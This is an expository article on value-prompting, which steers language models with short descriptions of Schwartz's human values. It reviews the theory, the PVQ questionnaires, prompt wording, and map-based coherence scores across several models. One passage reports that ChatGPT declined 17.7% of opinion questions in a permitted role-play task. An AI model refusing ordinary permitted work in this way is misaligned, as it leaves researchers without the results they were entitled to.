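# Value-Prompting: Steering Language Models with Short Descriptions of Human Values

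## Schwartz's theory of values and the questionnaires that measure it

Value-prompting is a method of steering a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting one word or word fragment after another. A researcher places one or two sentences about a psychological value, such as power or benevolence, before a task and asks the model to answer as a person who holds that value. The task may be a personality questionnaire, a choice between charities or a question about politics. Researchers hope to simulate people with different values and try out psychological studies on these simulated people.

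The two central studies of value-prompting both rely on the theory of human values that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz published in 1992, and both judge their models against people's answers to his questionnaires. *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2024) gave value-prompted models a questionnaire about values. *Teaching Values to Machines* (Yehudai, Rozen and Gera, 2026) extended this work to questionnaires about behaviour.

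### What counts as a value

Schwartz defines a value as a goal that holds across situations, varies in importance, and serves as a guiding principle in a person's life. *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* (Schwartz and Cieciuch, 2021) adds that values take effect through trade-offs. Most people would like both safety and excitement, but they differ in which they give up when they cannot have both.

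A value differs from a personality trait, which is an enduring tendency to act or feel in a certain way. A shy person need not regard shyness as a goal. An attitude is a judgement for or against a particular thing, such as immigration or a new tax, whereas a value such as security is relevant to both and to much else. A demographic attribute, such as age or occupation, is a fact about someone's circumstances, and any link to what that person wants is statistical. In *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of psychological tests on language models, Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) distinguish values from traits, morality and attitudes. They also caution that a model's score describes a regular pattern in its output and is not evidence of an inner psychological state.

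### Ten values, nineteen values and the circle

The original theory has ten values. Schwartz argued that they are likely to be universal because each serves at least one of three requirements that every society must meet: individuals' biological needs, the coordination of social life, and the survival and welfare of groups. The refined theory of 2012 divides the same range of values into nineteen. The rows below roughly follow the order of the original circle, so the first and last rows are neighbours on it.

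| Higher-order group | Value in the list of ten, and its goal | Values in the list of nineteen |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction: independent thought and action | Self-direction–thought, self-direction–action |
| Openness to change | Stimulation: excitement, novelty and challenge | Stimulation |
| On the border of openness to change and self-enhancement | Hedonism: pleasure for oneself | Hedonism |
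| Self-enhancement | Achievement: personal success by social standards | Achievement |
| Self-enhancement | Power: status, and control over people and resources | Power–dominance, power–resources |
| On the border of self-enhancement and conservation | (no separate value) | Face: protecting one's public image |
| Conservation | Security: safety and stability of society, relationships and self | Security–personal, security–societal |
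| Conservation | Tradition: commitment to the customs of one's culture or religion | Tradition |
| Conservation | Conformity: restraint from upsetting others or breaking norms | Conformity–rules, conformity–interpersonal |
| On the border of conservation and self-transcendence | (no separate value) | Humility |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence: the welfare of people close to oneself | Benevolence–dependability, benevolence–caring |
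| Self-transcendence | Universalism: tolerance and protection of all people and of nature | Universalism–concern, universalism–nature, universalism–tolerance |

The circular order of values comes from people's experience of making decisions. Taking a job abroad, for example, serves both stimulation and self-direction but sacrifices some security. People constantly face such combinations, and Schwartz claims that the resulting compatibilities and conflicts between goals give values a common order. Neighbours on the circle are compatible, compatibility falls with distance, and values on opposite sides conflict. Schwartz (2022) names power against universalism and tradition against hedonism as conflicts that occur nearly everywhere. The theory specifies the order of the values but not the size of the gaps between them, although drawings of the circle usually space them evenly.

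Schwartz compares the circle of values to a colour wheel, on which red shades into orange without a natural boundary. In 1992 he called his division into ten values arbitrary and expected that a better one might replace it. Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues proposed a replacement in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (2012). They looked for values whose definitions had several parts, then checked whether the parts separated in existing data, including maps of value items from 344 samples in 83 countries. Self-direction split cleanly into thought and action, but they left stimulation whole because the parts of its definition (excitement, novelty and challenge) did not separate.

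The finer list matters for prediction. Self-direction correlates with openness, one of the five broad personality traits, but a reanalysis of earlier data found that independence of thought accounted for the entire link. A study in Italy, Spain and Germany found that people who value societal security tend to see immigration as harmful, while valuing personal security did not predict this view. The lists of four, ten and nineteen values divide the same circle, so researchers can merge neighbouring narrow values to recover the broader ones. Readers can therefore also compare the nineteen-value results of Rozen and colleagues with the ten-value results of Yehudai and colleagues.

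### The Portrait Values Questionnaire

In Schwartz's first questionnaire, people rated abstract values directly. This worked less well with adolescents and people with little schooling, so he developed the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ), which never uses the word "value". Each item describes a person, and respondents rate how similar that person is to them. An item for self-direction–thought reads: "It is important to her to form her views independently." Respondents answer on a six-point scale from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). A 2 also means no likeness, and 3, 4 and 5 mean slight, moderate and clear likeness.

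Four of the six answers express some similarity. Schwartz and Cieciuch explain that people find it socially desirable to care about most values, so the scale needs finer distinctions among the answers that express similarity.

Yehudai and colleagues used the 40-item form, which measures the ten values. Rozen and colleagues used the 57-item revision, the PVQ-RR, which has three items for each of the nineteen values. Schwartz and Cieciuch say the power–dominance items are about making other people do what one says, but one of the three that Rozen and colleagues print in their appendix is about wanting admiration for one's abilities, which is closer to achievement. If the models saw the printed wording, their power–dominance scores measure something slightly different from the human scores.

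Survey researchers are still revising the questionnaire. Sommer, Dorer and colleagues (2025), in *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes*, describe a 20-item, gender-neutral version that the European Social Survey adopted for its 2025–26 round. In trial interviews, some Ukrainian refugees asked whether to answer as the person they were before the war or the person they had become since, and the team added the word "now" to the instructions.

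Raw answers need one correction before anyone can compare them, because some people tick high numbers throughout and others tick low ones. Suppose a questionnaire covered only four values:

| | Benevolence | Self-direction | Tradition | Power | Own average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, raw | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Ben, raw | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Both, centred | +1.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0 |

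Centring means subtracting a respondent's average score from each of their scores. Ben's raw score for benevolence equals Anna's for tradition, yet the two have identical priorities, as the centred scores show. A respondent's set of centred scores is their value profile.

Centring makes each respondent's scores sum to zero, so a high score on one value forces lower scores on others. With *k* values of equal variance, the average correlation between them must be −1/(*k* − 1), or about −0.06 for nineteen values. This lowers the correlations slightly overall but cannot determine which pairs correlate positively and which negatively, so centring alone cannot produce the circle.

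### What people answer

Human data contain two separate regularities, and a simulation can reproduce one without the other. The first is a ranking shared across cultures, in which people on average put benevolence near the top and power at the bottom. The second is the pattern of correlations between values. Respondents who rate power higher than average tend to rate universalism lower than average, even if nearly all of them rate universalism above power. A thousand copies of the average respondent would reproduce the ranking but show no correlations, because a correlation requires respondents to differ.

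The benchmark for both regularities is a study by Schwartz and Cieciuch. They pooled answers to the PVQ-RR from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups, collected between 2017 and 2020 in 32 language versions. They calculated the average centred score for each value in each group, then took the median across groups. The highest medians were for benevolence–caring (0.79), benevolence–dependability (0.73) and self-direction–action (0.60). Achievement was close to zero (0.08), and the lowest were tradition (−0.72), power–resources (−1.33) and power–dominance (−1.40). The ranking resembles the one that Schwartz and Bardi reported in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures* (2001), using the older survey of abstract values.

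Schwartz and Cieciuch analysed the correlations between values using multidimensional scaling, which draws a map with strongly correlated values close together. On the map for all groups combined, the nineteen values appeared in exactly the order the theory predicts. All 49 individual groups closely matched the combined map on its first dimension, and 40 did so on the second, where Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines clearly differed. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, later gave the PVQ-RR to 9,590 people in China and reported that it consistently measured the nineteen values and the four higher-order groups.

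Most of the 49 groups were convenience samples, and some were very young, with an average age of 19 in Costa Rica. The statistical tests also failed to show that a given score means the same level of importance in every culture, so Schwartz and Cieciuch decline to offer their averages as norms. They consider comparisons of rank order and of correlations sound, with some caution about self-enhancement. Checking whether a model places benevolence above power is therefore much more informative than measuring its exact distance from the human figure of 0.79. Results are also firmer for the four higher-order groups of values than for single narrow values. All four were reliable in every cultural group, whereas the three humility items were acceptably consistent with one another in only four cultural groups.

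### What models answer without a value prompt

Yehudai and colleagues, summarising earlier work, report that models without a value prompt often rank universalism and self-direction above power and tradition, which is broadly the human ranking. But Rozen and colleagues found that when models were given only the questionnaire, their answers did not resemble those of a human population. A model's answers either hardly varied from run to run or were inconsistent across items about the same value.

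Other instruments give different profiles. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) converted answers to the World Values Survey into scores on Schwartz's ten values and compared 106 models with about 95,000 human respondents. Stimulation ranked first for most of the leading commercial models, often followed closely by self-direction or hedonism. This ranking calls for caution because the same conversion ranks power second among humans, while the PVQ ranks it last. The two methods evidently measure power differently. The paper also found that 11 of 21 representative models varied less across their answers than the respondents in any national group varied among themselves. This finding seems more reliable because it compares models and people on the same scale.

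A model's "default profile" depends partly on how someone asks for it. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) gave models 5,144 situations and had them rate possible responses one at a time, choose between them, and write their own answers. For the 17 model set-ups with complete data, the order of the ten values in the ratings had a median correlation of 0.73 with the order in the choices, but only 0.43 with the order in the written answers.

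Even if a model's default answers were perfectly stable, they would not represent a population. Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, had 12 models and 35 people rank the same 140 moral statements. Two models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B, gave the same ranking on every run, so there was no variation from which to calculate a structure. People's values vary widely. Yehudai and colleagues cite research in which up to 53% of individuals had no single dominant value and the rest were divided among Schwartz's ten values. To study correlations, a researcher has to introduce this variety into the model's answers, and value-prompting does so by changing the person the model is asked to imitate.

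### Other theories of value

There are several alternatives to Schwartz's theory. Allport and Vernon proposed six types of value in 1931, and Rokeach listed 36 values in 1973. Gouveia's functional theory, one of the models in *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models*, groups 18 values into six types. Moral foundations theory and the theory of morality as cooperation cover only moral concerns. Schwartz's theory remains the most common choice. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a 2026 review, counted 34 articles that used it and 10 that used moral foundations theory.

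All of these start from human beings, and it is an open question whether their categories suit a language model. Biedma and colleagues (2024) instead derived a value system from descriptive words that models generated. Such a system may fit models better, but it has no body of human answers to compare them with. Zheng and colleagues kept to a fixed set of statements so that people and models would answer the same items and could be compared. Another reason to use Schwartz's theory for value-prompting is that, when a prompt mentions only one value, the circle predicts which others should rise with it and which should fall, whereas a plain list of values gives no basis for such predictions.

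## What a value prompt says and how its wording matters

Yehudai and colleagues steer a model towards power by putting two sentences before a task. The first is "Imagine that you are a person who greatly values power." The second defines power as social status, prestige, and control over people and resources. The task might be an item from the PVQ or a decision about whether to keep some money.

### The parts of the prompt

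The opening words are an instruction to imitate someone, so the model's answers describe an invented person. "Greatly" sets how strongly that person holds the value, because the aim is to portray someone with one dominant value. The name identifies the value, and the definition narrows its meaning. Without the definition, "power" could mean electricity, political office or physical strength, and "security" could mean a guard at a door.

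Yehudai and colleagues took all ten descriptions from a 1995 article by Schwartz and Lilach Sagiv. Using psychologists' definitions left them less room to adjust the wording until the results looked right. However, the descriptions differ in how much detail they give. The defining sentence for achievement has 11 words, while the one for benevolence has 26 because it adds examples such as being honest, forgiving and loyal. If the benevolence prompt changes a model's answers more than the achievement prompt does, the extra detail may be the reason. Yehudai and colleagues acknowledge that the precise wording may strongly affect how well models match human data.

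In their Value Anchor prompt, Rozen and colleagues give the usual questionnaire instructions, then tell the model to answer "as a person that is" followed by a phrase for the value, such as "being ambitious and successful" for achievement or "obeying all rules and laws" for conformity–rules. The prompt omits the value's formal definition and usually its name. The phrases come from the Best–Worst Refined Values scale, a separate questionnaire in which people pick the most and least important items from short lists. Rozen and colleagues chose it so that the prompt would refer to the same values as the PVQ-RR without repeating its items.

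The paper's appendix appears to swap two labels. It lists authority over other people under power–resources and the power of money under power–dominance. The model receives only the phrase, not the label, so a wrong label would not change its answers. It could distort any analysis that sorts the answers by anchor, but only slightly, because the two values are neighbours.

Rozen and colleagues also used a different task format, giving the model all 57 items at once, which lets it keep later answers consistent with earlier ones. When they instead presented the items in sequence to two Llama models, the Value Anchor results matched the human map about as well.

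### Early versions from 2023

In 2023, researchers tried several ways of putting values into prompts, using models that are now far out of date. In April, Fischer, Luczak-Roesch and Karl (*What does ChatGPT return about human values?*, 2023) asked ChatGPT to "elaborate on" a questionnaire item, a definition or just the name of a value, without asking it to imitate anyone. They counted the value words in its replies using a dictionary that links 1,068 words to Schwartz's ten values. On average, words for the intended value made up about 42% of all value words, compared with 10% expected by chance. This share differed by barely one percentage point between the three kinds of prompt.

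Bare names did worse on a second measure, which checked whether the intended value had the highest word count. Names failed this check three times, definitions once, and questionnaire items never. The name "stimulation" produced more self-direction words than stimulation words, and "universalism–concern" produced more benevolence words than universalism–concern words. Replies to "conformity–interpersonal" contained more universalism words than words for any other value.

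In May 2023, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues introduced a persona prompt in *Heterogeneous Value Alignment Evaluation for Large Language Models*. They asked models to describe a person with a given value system and then pretend to be that person, so the model wrote its own definition of the values. The values came from a different theory, social value orientation, which classifies people by how much they care about their own gains and those of others. The researchers still had to choose the value names carefully. They replaced "competitive" with "hyper-competitive" because the ordinary word does not necessarily mean wanting to get as far ahead of others as possible.

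Their test had the model make six choices about dividing coins with another player. If *s* is the average number of coins the model keeps and *o* the average it gives, its score is the angle arctan((*o* − 50)/(*s* − 50)). The target is 45° for someone who wants the best joint result and 0° for someone who cares only about their own gain.

The format of a task can distort the measurement. In one printed exchange, a model playing an altruist picked the option that gave it 85 coins and the other player 50, but explained that it was giving away 85 and keeping 50. It had apparently misread which number was its own. On its own, that choice scores exactly 0°, the selfish target, so the mistake would count as a lack of altruism.

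In *From Values to Opinions* (October 2023), Kang, Park and colleagues used whole value profiles rather than single values. They trained copies of LLaMA-7B on examples that reflected a target profile and called the results value-injected models. For comparison, they wrote prompts that listed all ten values, each scored from 1 to 6. The profiles came from a European survey of 54,763 people, so they could compare the models' answers with those of real groups.

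### Naming a value without defining it

The simplest way to shorten a value prompt is to drop the definition. To test the effect of this, Yehudai and colleagues asked models whether they agreed with statements about politics, religion, ethics and personality, then correlated the patterns of agreement for the four higher-order values. With full descriptions, conservation correlated negatively with openness to change, and so did self-enhancement with self-transcendence, as the circle predicts. When the prompts gave only the values' names, these oppositions were less consistent.

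This evidence is thin, consisting only of heatmaps, which are coloured grids of correlations, for four models (Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-235B, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B). The paper gives no summary statistic, so readers can see the direction of the difference but cannot judge its size or reliability. The ablation also covers only agreement with statements, and the paper reports no name-only results for the PVQ.

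Earlier results from Kang and colleagues support the same conclusion and include numbers. The researchers tested LLaMA with only value names and scores, then with definitions added. The errors below are average squared differences from the target, with all answers rescaled from 0 to 1.

| Task | Names and scores | Names, scores and definitions |
|---|---|---|
| PVQ | 0.196 | 0.189 |
| Everyday behaviour | 0.104 | 0.073 |
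| Survey opinions | 0.221 | 0.137 |

Definitions hardly helped on the PVQ, perhaps because its items already describe what each value involves. Definitions helped much more with behaviour and opinions, where the model has to infer how a value applies.

Definitions may help because models confuse neighbouring values when they have only the names. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,000 short Russian texts and asked which of Schwartz's ten values each text expressed, naming the values without defining them. Across 20 models, 68.3% of the answers were right, and about half of the wrong answers were values next to the right one on Schwartz's circle. Models labelled 29.5% of the universalism texts as benevolence but only 2.9% of the benevolence texts as universalism. In Fischer and colleagues' study, ChatGPT made the same substitution when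 it elaborated on "universalism–concern". A model that reads "universalism" this way would imitate someone who is kind to friends and miss the concern for strangers and nature.

This explanation remains a conjecture, because recognising a value in a text is a different task from acting it out. Some texts were also ambiguous. Pairs of human annotators, who did have definitions, chose the same value for only 62.4% of the texts.

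### Several values at once, and low values

Both central studies raise one value at a time, although real people hold all ten to different degrees. Kang and colleagues' prompts can express such mixtures, including values that matter little. For example, one profile scores tradition at 4.2 and benevolence at 2.1. LLaMA followed these prompts poorly. Even with definitions, it typically missed by about two points on the PVQ's six-point scale. ChatGPT came somewhat closer on the PVQ, but it declined to answer 17.7% of the opinion questions even though it was told to role-play.

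It is unclear whether a model can play down a value as well as it can emphasise one. Kang and colleagues do not report errors separately for high and low scores, and the central studies never prompt a model to reduce a value. A simple test would be to check whether prompting for low power affects the other values in much the same way as prompting for high universalism, as it should if the two are opposites on the circle. The test would need careful phrasing, because a prompt can express the same value through action or through restraint, a contrast that some training data also use.

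A prompt can also convey a whole value profile through example answers. Yehudai and colleagues gave models a PVQ completed by a value-prompted model in place of the usual description. They compared the links between values and behaviour in the models' answers with those in people. Averaged over seven models, the correlation with the human pattern was 0.59 for the description, 0.42 for the completed questionnaire and 0.56 for both.

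Results differ widely between models, which the averages don't show. GPT-OSS-120B did slightly better with the completed questionnaire than with the description (0.68 against 0.66), whereas Qwen3-235B fell from 0.56 to 0.17. A short description is the safer choice for an untested model, even though it contains far less information than the questionnaire's 40 answers. Other researchers also vary the prompt's content by selecting relevant values for each query.

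### Scoring prompts automatically

Anyone who wants to improve a value prompt needs a way to compare different wordings. Abbo and Belpaeme (2025), in *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models*, propose an automatic score. A classifier, a model that assigns labels to text, first checks whether a dialogue expresses a value. The language model then continues the dialogue under the prompt being tested, and the classifier checks again. Over many dialogues, the procedure counts how often the value was gained (*G*), retained (*R*), lost (*L*) or absent both times (*N*). The raw score is

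*S* = *G* + *R* − *L* − *N*/2.

*S* penalizes an absent value less than a lost one because some values do not suit every conversation. Abbo and Belpaeme then rescale *S* so that 0 is the worst possible result for those dialogues and 1 is the best.

They tried the method on 1,000 dialogues with a 13-billion-parameter model. A neutral prompt asked for a short response, and a value prompt asked for a short response that aligned with a named value. The results for self-direction show how the score works:

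| Prompt | Gained | Retained | Lost | Absent both times | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 175 | 192 | 118 | 515 | 0.39 |
| Naming self-direction | 550 | 292 | 18 | 140 | 0.85 |

The average score across all ten values rose from 0.57 to 0.83, although the prompt contained no definitions and no imagined person. Self-direction improved the most, and conformity improved the least, from 0.44 to 0.54.

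This is compatible with the name-only ablation because Abbo and Belpaeme measured only whether the named value appeared in the text, while the ablation examined how the patterns for different values relate to one another. A prompt could score perfectly on Abbo and Belpaeme's method without changing any other value. They leave effects on other values, and prompts for the opposite of a value, to future work.

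The score's main advantage is that a program can use it to search through more wordings than anyone could compare by inspecting heatmaps. Its main weakness is that it depends on a classifier with an F1 of only 0.66 on test data, where 1 would mean no missed values and no false detections. A search might therefore find wordings that score well because of the classifier's errors rather than because they steer the model well.

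### Words shared by the prompt and the test

A model told to express tradition can write the word "tradition", and a classifier may count that as success. Questionnaires have a similar problem when their items share words with the value descriptions. Each of the three PVQ items that Kang and colleagues print as examples shares a word or word stem with the matching description in Yehudai and colleagues. The Value Anchor from Rozen and colleagues has less overlap, but still some.

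| Prompt | Value | Wording of the prompt | Wording of the test item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yehudai and colleagues | Hedonism | "pleasure and sensuous gratification" | "things that give him pleasure" |
| Yehudai and colleagues | Self-direction | "creativity, freedom, and curiosity" | "new ideas and being creative" |
| Yehudai and colleagues | Universalism | "environmental protection" | "Looking after the environment" |
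| Rozen and colleagues | Conformity–interpersonal | "never upset or annoy others" | "never to annoy anyone" |
| Rozen and colleagues | Self-direction–thought | "your own original ideas and opinions" | "form his views independently" |

The overlap in wording matters most for the value in the prompt. If a model is prompted to value pleasure and then agrees with an item about pleasure, it has followed an instruction but may only have matched words. Its answers about values not mentioned in the prompt are more informative. The power prompt shares almost no wording with the item about looking after the environment, so word matching cannot easily explain a low rating on that item. A fair analysis therefore reports results for the prompted value separately from the others.

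In an early check on the questionnaire's vocabulary, Fischer and colleagues counted dictionary words in the 57 items of the PVQ-RR and mapped the values from those counts alone. The map did not reproduce the circle, which suggests that the structure does not come simply from items about neighbouring values sharing words. The check was weak because the counts were low. The achievement items, for example, contained only one word from the achievement list. ChatGPT's replies to those items still contained more achievement words than words for any other value, so it was doing more than repeating the items' words.

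A test can also avoid the vocabulary of values. The coin choices used by Zhang and colleagues nearly do this, since the options are pairs of numbers. But in the version without a self-written goal, every question came with a reminder of the assigned value system, so the test could not show whether the persona would last without reminders.

Even if the prompt and the questionnaire share no words, a model could still recognise the theory. The descriptions in Yehudai and colleagues closely follow published definitions, so a model trained on text about Schwartz's circle could answer as the theory predicts. The Value Anchor gives fewer clues because it usually omits the names of the values, although its phrases also come from a published scale. A stricter test would describe each person in newly written everyday language, use several paraphrases, and check that none shares distinctive words with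 the questionnaire.

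## Testing whether the induced profile is coherent

A profile is coherent if the model's answers about values the prompt didn't mention fit together as a person's answers do. For example, high ratings for power should go with low ratings for universalism. Rozen et al. and Yehudai et al. both test this by drawing a map of the values from the model's answers and measuring how far it differs from the human map.

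### From questionnaires to a single number

The procedure starts with many completed questionnaires. In Rozen and colleagues' notation, *X*ᵢⱼₖ is the answer, from 1 to 6, to item *j* about value *i* in run *k*. The centred score for a value is the average of its three items minus *m*ₖ, the average of all 57 answers in that run:

*v*ᵢₖ = (*X*ᵢ₁ₖ + *X*ᵢ₂ₖ + *X*ᵢ₃ₖ)/3 − *m*ₖ

The next step is to correlate the scores for each pair of values across all the runs. If *v̄*ᵢ is the average score for value *i* over the runs, the correlation between values *i* and *h* is

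*C*ᵢₕ = Σₖ(*v*ᵢₖ − *v̄*ᵢ)(*v*ₕₖ − *v̄*ₕ) / √[Σₖ(*v*ᵢₖ − *v̄*ᵢ)² · Σₖ(*v*ₕₖ − *v̄*ₕ)²]

Ten values give 45 such correlations and nineteen give 171, too many to compare by eye.

Multidimensional scaling (MDS), which Schwartz and Cieciuch applied to human answers, turns these correlations into a map. It assigns each value a point on a plane and moves the points to minimise Σ(δᵢₕ − *D*ᵢₕ)², where *D*ᵢₕ is the distance between two points and δᵢₕ is a target distance that grows as the correlation falls. Points on a plane can rarely match every target distance, and researchers call the remaining error stress. A common variant, ordinal MDS, uses only the order of the correlations, so pairs with higher correlations should lie closer together.

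Correlations determine the relative distances between points but not which way up the map is. Two equally good maps can therefore differ in rotation, position and size, or be mirror images. Procrustes alignment removes these differences. If *x*ᵢ is the position of value *i* on the human map and *y*ᵢ its position on the model's map, the method looks for a scaling factor *s*, a rotation or reflection *T* and a shift *t* that minimise

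*L* = Σᵢ ‖*x*ᵢ − (*s* *y*ᵢ*T* + *t*)‖²

*A Note on Procrustean Fittings of Noisy Configurations* (Borg and Mair, 2022) gives the solution. Both maps are centred on the origin, so the shift is zero, and their coordinates are stacked in matrices *X* and *Y*. A singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into two rotations and a stretch, gives *X*ᵀ*Y* = *U*Σ*V*ᵀ. The best rotation is then *T* = *VU*ᵀ, and the best scaling is *s* = trace(*X*ᵀ*YT*)/trace(*Y*ᵀ*Y*).

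The mismatch, or disparity, *d* is the remaining value of *L* divided by the sum of squared distances of the human points from their centre. It runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no match. Yehudai and colleagues define their similarity score as

*S* = 1 − *d*

Algebraically, *S* equals *r*², the squared correlation between the coordinates of the human map and those of the aligned model map. This fits the results of Rozen and colleagues, who report correlations of 0.87 to 0.95 for the Value Anchor and mismatches of 0.10 to 0.23, since √(1 − 0.10) is 0.95 and √(1 − 0.23) is 0.88. Yehudai and colleagues call their scores correlations, but their formula gives squared correlations. Most of their scores lie between 0.7 and 0.9. On the same scale, the Value Anchor scores of Rozen and colleagues run from 0.77 to 0.90, so the two studies' results are closer than they appear from the published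 figures.

A small example shows which errors the score penalises. Suppose the human map has only the four higher-order values, placed at the corners of a square in the order self-transcendence, openness to change, self-enhancement, conservation. If a model's map swaps openness to change and self-enhancement, each value sits opposite the wrong one, and *d* is 0.75. If it swaps self-transcendence and self-enhancement, *d* is 0, because the result is a mirror image that keeps every opposition. The score depends on which values conflict, not on which ones respondents consider important, so a simulated population that valued power above everything could still match the human map perfectly.

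The square root of the mismatch *d* is how far a value typically lies from its human position, as a fraction of the map's radius. At a mismatch of 0.10, this distance is about a third of the radius, which is roughly the gap between neighbours when nineteen values are evenly spaced around a circle. At 0.23, it is about one and a half gaps. At 0.70, it is more than four fifths of the radius, which makes the map of little use.

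### Five prompts compared

Rozen and colleagues applied this test to six models, all now several generations old: GPT-4-0314, Gemini 1.0 Pro, Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters), and Gemma 2 (9 and 27 billion). Each model completed the PVQ-RR 300 times under each of five prompts at a temperature of 0, and another 300 times per prompt at 0.7. Temperature controls how random the model's word choice is, and at 0 the model always picks the most probable word. The full design called for 18,000 questionnaires.

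The simplest prompt was the questionnaire alone, and the second was the Value Anchor. The demographic prompt described a person by a random age between 18 and 75, gender, occupation and hobby, such as a 70-year-old farm worker who enjoys dancing. For the generated-persona prompt, the model first wrote its own character in two or three sentences. Gemini's characters included a 25-year-old marketing manager who loves spending time with friends and is always up for a challenge. The names prompt gave only a title and a surname, such as "Ms. Garcia", with 60 combinations from each of five ethnic groups.

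The table shows the mismatch with the human map, where lower is better. The averages leave out the missing scores.

| Model | Temperature | Bare questionnaire | Value Anchor | Demographics | Generated persona | Names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-0314 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4-0314 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0 | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.71 |
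| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.7 | 0.69 | 0.11 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7 | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0 | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.7 | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
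| Gemma 2 27B | 0 | none | 0.16 | none | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.7 | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Average | | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.39 |

The Value Anchor had the lower mismatch in 44 of the 46 possible comparisons with another prompt. The two exceptions were GPT-4 at the higher temperature, which did equally well with generated personas, and Gemma 2 27B, which did slightly better with random demographics. Two other comparisons were close. GPT-4 did almost as well with generated personas at the lower temperature, and Gemma 2 9B came within 0.01 of its anchor score when given only names. The anchor's main advantage is reliability, since its worst score was 0.23, while each of the other prompts gave at least one model a mismatch above 0.55.

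The comparison also favours the anchor because it is the only one of the five prompts that deliberately refers to values, and its nineteen versions cover the whole circle. Two people of the same age and occupation can have opposite values, and a demographic prompt gives the model no reason to answer differently for them. The results therefore show that a short phrase about a value efficiently produces human-like differences, but not that the models know nothing about how age or occupation relates to values.

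Temperature changed the anchor scores by at most 0.02, but it changed some of the others much more. Gemma 2 9B's mismatch on the bare questionnaire rose from 0.42 to 0.82, and Gemini's on demographics rose from 0.42 to 0.75. At a temperature of 0, 300 copies of the bare questionnaire should produce nearly identical answers, and correlations calculated from such small differences are unstable. One of the two missing scores is missing because Gemma 2 27B gave some values the same score in every run, which left no variation to correlate. The other is missing because the model's answers to the demographic prompt were not in a usable form.

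The anchor results were also stable when Rozen and colleagues gave the two Llama models the items in sequence instead of all at once. The mismatch stayed at 0.18 for the smaller model at temperature 0, and rose only from 0.10 to 0.14 for the larger one. Results for the other prompts were less stable. For the larger model, the mismatch for generated personas at temperature 0 fell from 0.37 to 0.20, and the mismatch for names at temperature 0.7 rose from 0.44 to 0.69. Agreement with the human ranking did not differ significantly between the two formats for any prompt.

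This check supports the anchor result but is weaker than it looks. In the sequential format, the printed scores for anchors, demographics and personas are identical at both temperatures in both models, so the second temperature adds little independent evidence. A stricter test would clear the conversation after every item so that the model couldn't match its earlier answers.

### Why agreement on rankings is not enough

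Rozen and colleagues also compared the average importance of each value with the human order. They used Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*g*ᵢ²/[*n*(*n*² − 1)],

where *g*ᵢ is the difference between a value's rank in the model and its rank among people, and *n* is 19. Many combinations of model and prompt scored above 0.8, and the Value Anchor scored between 0.75 and 0.85. The clear failure was GPT-4 with the bare questionnaire. It put conformity–rules first, although people put it 16th, and benevolence–caring 18th, although people put it first.

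With Gemini at temperature 0, a prompt could reproduce the human ranking of values well and still produce a poor map of them. The ranks that Rozen and colleagues print give a correlation with the human order of about 0.84 for the names prompt and 0.79 for the Value Anchor, but the mismatch between maps was 0.71 for names and 0.11 for the anchor. At a temperature of 0.7, the names prompt produced a much worse ranking, with a correlation of about 0.49, but a somewhat better map, with a mismatch of 0.57.

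The two measures differ because a model can get the ranking right without varying its answers. A model can learn from ordinary text that most people praise kindness and few admit to wanting power, then give roughly those answers whatever name it is given. GPT-4 did something close to this with the names prompt at temperature 0. Six values, including benevolence–caring and self-direction–thought, had the same average centred score of 0.66.

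### What a random map would score

Procrustes alignment finds the best available fit, so even two meaningless maps will agree to some extent. Borg and Mair measured this by aligning maps of randomly placed points. With 13 points per map, the coordinates correlated at 0.37 on average (standard deviation 0.11), which corresponds to a mismatch of about 0.85. With 50 points, the average correlation fell to 0.19, which corresponds to a mismatch of about 0.96.

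The chance correlation is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of points. By that rule, random maps would have a mismatch of about 0.9 for nineteen values and 0.8 for ten, and around one random nineteen-value map in twenty would score below 0.8. Several results for the bare questionnaire are no better than chance, including both of GPT-4's and Gemini's at temperature 0. Others, such as Llama 3.1 70B's 0.44, are clearly better. All twelve anchor scores are far outside the random range.

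The number of points also affects comparisons between the two central studies, because random maps would have a similarity score of about 0.2 on the ten values of Yehudai and colleagues but only about 0.1 on the nineteen of Rozen and colleagues. Langeheine (1982), in *Statistical Evaluation of Measures of Fit*, found the same pattern in simulations with 5 to 30 points and published cut-offs that random maps exceed only 5% of the time.

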